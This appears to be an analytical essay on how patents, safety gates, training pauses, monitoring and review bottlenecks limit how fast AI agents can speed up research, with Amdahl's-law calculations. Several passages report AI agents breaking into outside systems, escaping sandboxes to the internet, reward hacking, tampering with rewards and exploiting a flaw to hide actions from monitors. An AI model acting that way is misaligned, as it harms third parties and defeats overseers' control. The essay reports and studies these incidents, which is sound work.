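### A person has to sign

Under US patent law, an inventor must be human. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided this in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a case about an AI system called DABUS, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result about the same system in 2023. Guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office in November 2025 treats AI as a tool. A person who used AI must still have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in their own mind.

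These rules don't stop an agent from discovering things. But if no person conceived an invention, nobody can patent it, and drug companies rely on patents to earn back the cost of trials. If a system like Robin suggested a use for a drug, a company that wanted to patent that use would need to show which person conceived it. Anyone who wants a patent therefore has a reason to keep people involved in the thinking, the part of the work that agents speed up most.

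American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells journals not to list AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for the work.

An AI system isn't a legal person, so anyone it harms has to seek compensation from a person or an organisation. In American drug trials, the lead investigator at each site signs a form promising to conduct or supervise the study personally. Taking responsibility properly means reading the work, so one scientist can answer only for as much as they have time to check.

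In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) call for three safeguards on agents that can start physical experiments: explicit limits on what the agents may do without permission, records that an auditor can follow, and points at which a person must approve the next step. They consider instructions in ordinary language too weak a safeguard, because agents have recently acted outside their intended limits. Each required approval makes a fast agent wait for a person, who may be off work for the night or weekend.

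### Who may use the strongest models

Automated researchers don't need visas, but governments can restrict who uses them by nationality. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. Read literally, such an order covers a foreign postdoc in an American laboratory as well as foreign researchers abroad.

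Developers also restrict access themselves, sometimes for safety reasons. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety gates. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to offer them to more defenders later.

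The safeguards can also interrupt research that has nothing to do with cyberattacks. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitors may stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Most automated research involves such tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops. If a false alarm stops a task at six in the evening and nobody looks until nine the next morning, an agent working at 30 times human speed loses the equivalent of 450 hours of human work.

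### Outside checks on developers

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't have to get approval before they train a model. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asks for changes that would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.

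Outside audits of AI companies are mostly voluntary so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, calls for similar steps. Embedded evaluators can inspect a company's systems while research continues, so they should cause less delay than an audit at the end.

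Safety reviews can also reveal real problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

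Amodei wants to make such checks compulsory. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he proposes that companies assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Such a law would turn some of the companies' own safety checks into legal approvals on a regulator's timetable.

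### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their research while they improved their safeguards.

Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. Developers set the tasks in "environments", which can include a computer for the model to use. A capable model in a badly isolated environment can do damage before its release, so developers now place safety gates on training as well as release.

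| Company and period | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
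| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced its two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the pause was over. Many other jobs involving Astra were still waiting then, because each had to be moved to a more secure environment. OpenAI moved safety research first. By 1 September it had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

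Some of the delay came from concern about Astra's abilities rather than the break-in, in which Astra played no part. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. It slowed development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's pauses began before the July incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says it discarded three days of training in February because a model was learning to reward hack, or earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. An April freeze on new environments gave staff time to rebuild the checking process, and they found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.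 Journals have had similar backlogs, but Anthropic could clear its own by ordering everyone to stop adding environments.

OpenAI stopped work in September after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause (the Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it repaired these before resuming.

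Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and safety work wasn't ready. This latest delay did not follow an incident. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for part of the lost time.

Outsiders can't verify most of these dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. The essay still accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic's share prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

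### What a halt costs

An agent running at 30 times human speed, the speed in Forethought's scenario, does 30 days of one person's work in a calendar day. If it stops for 14 days, the work it forgoes is

14 × 30 = 420 days,

or nearly 14 months. A person who stops for the same fortnight forgoes 14 days of work. Safety gates and approvals take calendar time, so they cost more forgone work as the researcher gets faster.

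The table applies a 14-day halt to a project that would take one person 300 days.

| Speed compared with a person | Work forgone | Project time without the halt | Share of total time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 300 days | 4% |
| 5 | 70 days | 60 days | 19% |
| 30 | 420 days | 10 days | 58% |
| 100 | 1,400 days | 3 days | 82% |

The halt is a nuisance at human speed, but for the two fastest agents it lasts longer than the research. The same is true of waiting for a committee that meets once a month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions trying to keep up with AI to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello.

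The 420 days are the amount of work lost, but the project finishes 14 days late whether a person or an agent does it. The agent may also have other work to do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and other research continued at the company in August. If a halt stops only a quarter of an owner's agents, the average loss is 105 days of work per agent rather than 420. The chips can also serve customers in the meantime, which a laid-off laboratory technician can't do.

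Actual research is nowhere near 30 times as fast. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that speed, a complete 14-day halt would lose at most as much progress as people used to make in 28 days. If the staff could keep working at the old pace without their agents, the loss would be about 14 days of progress at that pace.

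Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The previous model can keep working during the wait, so the company loses only the difference between the work the two models would do. If the old model works at 25 times human speed and the new one at 30, a 14-day wait loses 5 × 14 = 70 days of human-speed work per agent. A wait of 60 to 90 days loses 300 to 450, compared with the 1,800 to 2,700 that would be lost if all work stopped.

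The rule is meant to delay that difference. Amodei wants to prevent a new model from starting on its successor at once, because each generation could then arrive faster than the last. The bigger the improvement between models, the more work the wait delays. The rule exempts alignment and security research, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work.

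Monitoring can reduce the amount of work done more than the pauses do. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. If a company monitored all its agents and couldn't get more chips, it could run only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much agent work as before. Over a year, it would lose as much work as in a complete halt of 61 days, which is longer than four two-week pauses. OpenAI's actual loss is smaller because the system doesn't cover everything, and the overhead varies widely between tasks.

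### Friction or protection

The best evidence that the gates are a burden comes from OpenAI, which says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it added that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

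How much a pause hurts a company's competitive position depends on whether its competitors also pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use nearly half of a three-month lead. If every company waited six weeks, nobody's position would change, which helps to explain why both Amodei and OpenAI's leaders now ask for common rules. A company that already has strong safeguards would also benefit from rules that slow its competitors, so their support is not purely a sign of concern about safety.

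The gates may also protect research, because research stops when safeguards fail. OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that's right, applying them to the July evaluation might have avoided a two-week pause and a longer delay to the company's largest run. It would also have avoided the investigation. Experts told Fortune that the computing alone for that investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

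To test what happens without its quality checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that those checks had identified as open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave to the same degree. The company suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents.

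The experiment makes this plausible, but it can't show how many incidents the checks prevented, because Anthropic trained the model on a concentrated selection of bad environments, while an ordinary training run without checks would contain a mixture of good and bad ones. The checks also let some problems through. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic thinks flaws of this kind contributed to its own incidents.

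A simple calculation compares the time a check takes with the time it might save. Suppose a check takes *g* days and reduces the probability of a stoppage lasting *L* days by *p*. It saves research time on average if

*pL* > *g*.

A two-day check is worth the delay if it makes a 14-day stoppage at least 14 percentage points less likely. This threshold doesn't depend on how fast the agents work, because a faster agent loses proportionally more work during both the check and the stoppage. The growing loss from a halt is therefore as much a reason to prevent stoppages as to remove checks. Nobody has measured how much any of the checks in use reduces the chance of a stoppage, so the threshold can't be used to determine whether a particular check is worth the delay.

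The condition also leaves out harm to others. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and their losses don't appear in its research schedule. Rivals lose time too. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation, and Anthropic then paused its own tests. A company that counts only its own delays will probably choose weaker gates than would be best for everyone.

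Speed also makes it harder for people to step in. When OpenAI's monitors find something suspicious, the system should alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In that hour, an agent working at 30 times human speed could do as much damage as a person could in 30 hours. Automatic systems that block an action before it happens avoid this delay, as Anthropic's new one does in evaluations, but they make false alarms more disruptive.

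Jimenez and colleagues argue that rules do more than hold technology back, because driving licences and drug regulation made cars and medicines usable on a large scale. Hospitals might similarly refuse to let an agent order experiments until somebody could inspect its records and stop it. This argument supports rules that make people willing to use agents, but it doesn't justify every delay caused by committee review.

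Others think the present gates do far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that the United States could slow down for that long without an international agreement, because its lead over China is much shorter than that, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to seek one. On that view, a 14-day wait delays research too little to make much difference.

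## How much of the slowdown agents could avoid

An agent that doesn't have to apply for funding saves a lot of time if applications would otherwise take up half of the project, but hardly any if the project spends ten years in clinical trials. To estimate how much faster research could become, we need to know how long each step takes, how much agents speed it up, and which frictions return in another form. Few of these numbers come from measurements, so the calculations here illustrate how the frictions combine and are not forecasts.

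### Adding up the steps

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. It works for research projects too. Suppose the steps of a project follow one another, step *i* takes a share *f*ᵢ of the total time, and agents do that step *s*ᵢ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1/Σ(*f*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ).

The sum is the share of the original time that remains. A step that agents leave unchanged adds its full share, and a step they eliminate adds nothing.

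Suppose administration takes up 40% of a project's duration, close to the 42% of research time in the American survey. Without it, 60% of the time remains, so the project runs at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. If half of the administration returns in another form, such as requests for compute, 80% of the time remains and the project runs at most 1.25 times as fast.

Agents also think faster than people. Suppose a project is 40% administration, 30% thinking and 30% waiting for experiments or other people, and agents think 30 times as fast as people, as in Forethought's scenario.

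| What happens to administration | Share of the original time that remains | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All of it stays | 0.40 + 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Half of it returns | 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.51 | 2.0 |
| It disappears | 0.00 + 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31 | 3.2 |

Faster thinking alone gives a speed-up of 1.4, and removing administration alone gives 1.67. Together they give 3.2, because each delay makes up a larger share of the project once the other is cut. Speeding up the agent further would then add almost nothing, since even instant thinking would only raise *S* to 3.3.

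The 40% figure is unreliable here because the survey counted working hours and the formula needs calendar time. A scientist who writes a proposal while cells grow in an incubator wouldn't finish the experiment sooner if there were no proposal to write. On the other hand, a form that takes two days to fill in may lead to a wait of several months.

Research organisations can also rearrange their work around a delay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted where its staff could run the Astra model, and that the computing they gave to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by a further 59% in a week. Work on other models made up for about 85% of that fall, although the Astra projects still had to wait.

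The formula also describes a single project. An owner with ten times as many agents could run ten times as many projects without finishing any of them sooner. Together, the projects would still produce ten times as many results, unless they all needed the same microscope or the same few reviewers.

### Three fields compared

The shares differ so much between fields that a single figure for all of science would mean little. All the shares in the next table are assumptions, and agents are again assumed to think 30 times as fast as people.

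| Field | Administration and approval | Thinking, coding and writing | Experiments and outside checks | Speed-up if administration stays | If half returns | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30% | 60% | 10% | 2.4 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| AI research in a company | 10% | 50% | 40% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Drug development | 25% | 5% | 70% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Removing administration would speed up mathematics the most, because little else would delay the agents. But the speed-up would reach 8.3 only if somebody still checked each result as promptly as before. If a backlog doubled the checking time from 10% to 20% of the original project time, the speed-up would fall to 4.5.

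On these assumptions, institutional friction makes little difference to AI research, because the experiments take 40% of the time however easily a team gets its chips. To reach a tenfold speed-up, a company would need to get through its experiments almost five times as fast as well, perhaps by choosing them better or testing ideas on smaller models. (The researchers whom Forethought interviewed expected a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times.)

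These assumptions would be hard to replace with real numbers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The report found little data on what AI research consists of, and cites one small interview study that divided it into six kinds of task.

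Even the most favourable case speeds up drug development by a factor of only 1.4. That case is also the least realistic of the three, since much of the administration consists of approvals that protect patients. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects drug trials to be one of the slow steps that AI exposes as it spreads through the economy. He expects this even though he thinks it more likely than not that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

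The formula leaves out any gain from testing better candidates, because it measures how long a project takes and not how likely it is to succeed.

### The long decline in research productivity

How much time institutions take up today is a separate question from why research has become less productive over the decades. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If scientists had always spent 40% of their time on administration, it would explain none of this decline in productivity, but removing it would still make research up to 1.67 times as fast.

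Administrative burden can explain a decline in research productivity only if the burden has grown. The American surveys suggest little growth between 2012 and 2018, but they don't cover the decades before. Even if administration had risen from 10% of research time to 42%, the time left for research would have fallen from 90% to 58%, making scientists less productive by a factor of 1.55. If research productivity has fallen to a tenth of its old level, something else has to account for the remaining factor of about 6.4.

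Because these factors multiply, their shares of the decline should be proportional to their logarithms. Lost time then explains log 1.55/log 10, or 19%, of a tenfold fall. Institutions could explain much more than that only if they also make scientists choose worse projects, as Requarth argues they do.

Agents would escape only some of the institutional part of the decline. The share of the decline they could reverse is therefore the share due to institutions multiplied by the fraction of that share they could avoid. The table applies this to the same tenfold fall, with values chosen to show the range.

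| Case | Share of the decline due to institutions | Share of that which agents avoid | Share of the decline reversed | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 1.06 times |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 15% | 1.4 times |
| High | 60% | 80% | 48% | 3.0 times |

The share of the slowdown that agents could reverse is nearly twenty times as large in the high case as in the low one, and both cases are hard to rule out. Even in the high case, research would recover less than a third of its old productivity. Agents could still do far more by thinking faster or working in greater numbers, but those gains wouldn't come from escaping institutions.

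Two kinds of evidence would narrow the range. Funders could give long grants with few conditions to randomly chosen scientists and follow their work for ten years or more, which would show how many discoveries the usual conditions prevent, as well as how many hours they take up. Research organisations could estimate how much of the slowdown agents could avoid by keeping dated records of projects by people and by agents, noting what each project was waiting for whenever it stopped. Agents' software already logs most of what they do, so this would be much easier than asking scientists to remember how they spent a year.

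### From code to finished software

Software companies already keep such records, and much of AI research is software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it joins the shared code. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

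AI may not have caused all of that. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they took up AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated the gain at 1.46 times. They call the exact size uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

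The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People left written comments on about 21% of all pull requests, down from 39%.

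The company avoided a backlog by checking changes less carefully, or at least with fewer people. So far this seems to have done no harm, as developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes afterwards. He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects that nobody has traced yet and code that will be hard to maintain. A scientific field that relaxed its checks like this might not notice the damage for years, because a false finding doesn't cause an obvious failure like a program crash.

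Much work also remains between a pull request and software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

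We can use Amdahl's law to estimate from these figures how much of the work behind a release was coding. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases only 1.3 times as frequent, that share would have been about 36%. Even instant coding would then increase releases by at most about 56%. This estimate is rough, because a developer can record more changes without getting more done.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, the later stages at which people still have to review and launch the software. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. With equal weights in the substitution formula, unlimited AI output at one stage would raise that stage's results by only 26%.

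They also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products had risen, but total use of new products in their first three months had not. Either many of the additional products were poor or users hadn't found them yet, and the data can't show which.

### What AI companies count

OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Agent hours don't measure how much research the agents produced.

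The same announcement describes a friction that has shrunk. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has dropped because agents now solve many of these problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Researchers who would once have waited for a colleague's help can keep working.

Agents still often wait for people. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. Suppose an agent works at 30 times human speed and finishes a four-hour task in eight minutes of work, but waits half an hour for an answer. The task then takes 38 minutes, and the speed-up falls from 30 to about 6. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

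Anthropic's figures shrink as they get closer to progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the following two measures, both from inside the company:

- In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- In March 2026, the median answer among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

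METR, the outside evaluator, found that AI's help had a smaller effect on the models themselves, nearly doubling their rate of improvement. The three figures cover different periods and can't be compared exactly, but the drop resembles the one from code changes to releases.

Readers have good reason to distrust the staff estimate. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

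Experiments that measure how much AI speeds up work are also hard to run. In early 2025, METR timed experienced programmers and found that AI tools made them 20% slower. It began a larger experiment that August, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) says this probably biases the estimated speed-up downwards, and considers the results unreliable. As researchers come to depend on agents, it will get harder to find a comparison group willing to work without them.

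An Anthropic experiment shows how a large research gain can shrink before it is put to use. The company had agents study whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one well enough to bring out its full ability. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, with about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents had made the experiments fast and cheap, but someone still had to find a version of the method that worked on the models the company needed it for.

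Checking has become a constraint at Anthropic too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company calls its shortage of human code review a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change. In a test, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest for people to find.

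### Whether the gains feed on themselves

AI research differs from other fields in that its results can speed up the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would sustain itself, so that progress kept accelerating without additional people or chips. In their model, this requires

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

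Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train an equally good model. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and put the last factor at about 6.5.

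The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To see how close companies are to this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI helped engineers, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive over that period. If that is right, each point raised productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%, which is below the threshold, and the true gain was probably lower. If productivity only doubled, each point raised it by about 4%. To pass the threshold, AI would have had to make the staff about nine times as productive.

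The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it rises tenfold. With that figure and all else equal, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so AI could still cross the threshold even though it has stayed below it over the past year and a half.

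Other evidence points towards slower growth. Some algorithmic improvements help only very large models, so a company may need more chips before it can benefit from them. Growth could also speed up only briefly if training a model involves two processes and agents can improve only one of them. However efficient that one becomes, the total computation can't fall below what the other needs. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computation instead of time.

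Institutions can reduce how much a more capable model adds to research, for example by making every new idea wait for a person's approval or for chips. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects bureaucracy and office politics to keep shaping how AI companies allocate compute, and expects allocation to be much harder to automate than coding. The essay doesn't settle on one forecast. In its scenarios, automation raises the yearly gain in efficiency by as little as 20% or as much as tenfold.

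Companies could narrow this range by publishing a few numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing internally, how much research money they spend on people, data, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Toner and colleagues also want better data, but they doubt it would end the argument. The experts at their workshop disagreed about how AI research works, so one group could interpret the same figures as the start of an explosion and another as the approach of a plateau.

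### Whether more output could slow science

All these estimates assume that more research brings at least some more progress. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question this in their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* They point out that the number of papers has grown enormously while progress, by many measures, has stayed level or slowed. They think this growth may be part of the cause. Researchers with too much to read turn to work that is already famous, so new ideas get less attention, and the pressure to publish favours quick, safe projects. AI could make both problems worse.

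Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could hold back understanding by helping scientists get good predictions out of a wrong theory, which would give them less reason to look for a new one. Astronomers once improved their predictions this way, by adding more and more circles to a model with the Earth at its centre.

When a field produces more good research, its members may still find less of it. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 are valuable, and its members have time to read 100 chosen at random. On average, they find ten valuable ones. If the field uses AI to publish 3,000 papers, of which 150 are valuable, members who still read only 100 find five on average, half as many as before, even though the field has produced 50% more valuable papers.

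Hao, Xu and colleagues provide some support for the argument. They found that AI use was associated with more papers on a narrower range of topics. But a slightly narrower range doesn't necessarily slow progress. If a whole field followed this pattern, with three times as many papers on 95% as many topics, the average topic would get about 3.2 times as many papers as before. Whether science would be worse off depends on what was in the missing 5%, which a count of topics can't show.

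The growth in papers without faster progress is also weak evidence by itself that the extra papers caused the slowdown. If ideas are getting harder to find, scientists would need more and more papers to keep the same pace, and the extra papers would be a response to the slowdown.

Agents might also ease the shortage of attention. In the example, an AI system that helped readers get through 200 papers instead of 100 would let them find ten valuable ones again, and a system that helped more than that would leave them better off than before. This works only if the system recognises unusual ideas. The agents on alphaXiv herded around early leaders, which is some reason to doubt that it would.

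Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI research. Anthropic describes progress there as mostly incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. They can often tell within days whether a change has improved a model, even if they don't understand why it worked and nobody writes a paper about it. The argument is stronger in fields where a wrong theory can remain accepted for decades.

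The app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied offer a rough comparison, because AI has already raised output there. Developers launched more products, but a larger share failed to reach even a modest audience. Total use of new products neither rose nor fell, which is better evidence that much of the additional output has little value than that it does harm.
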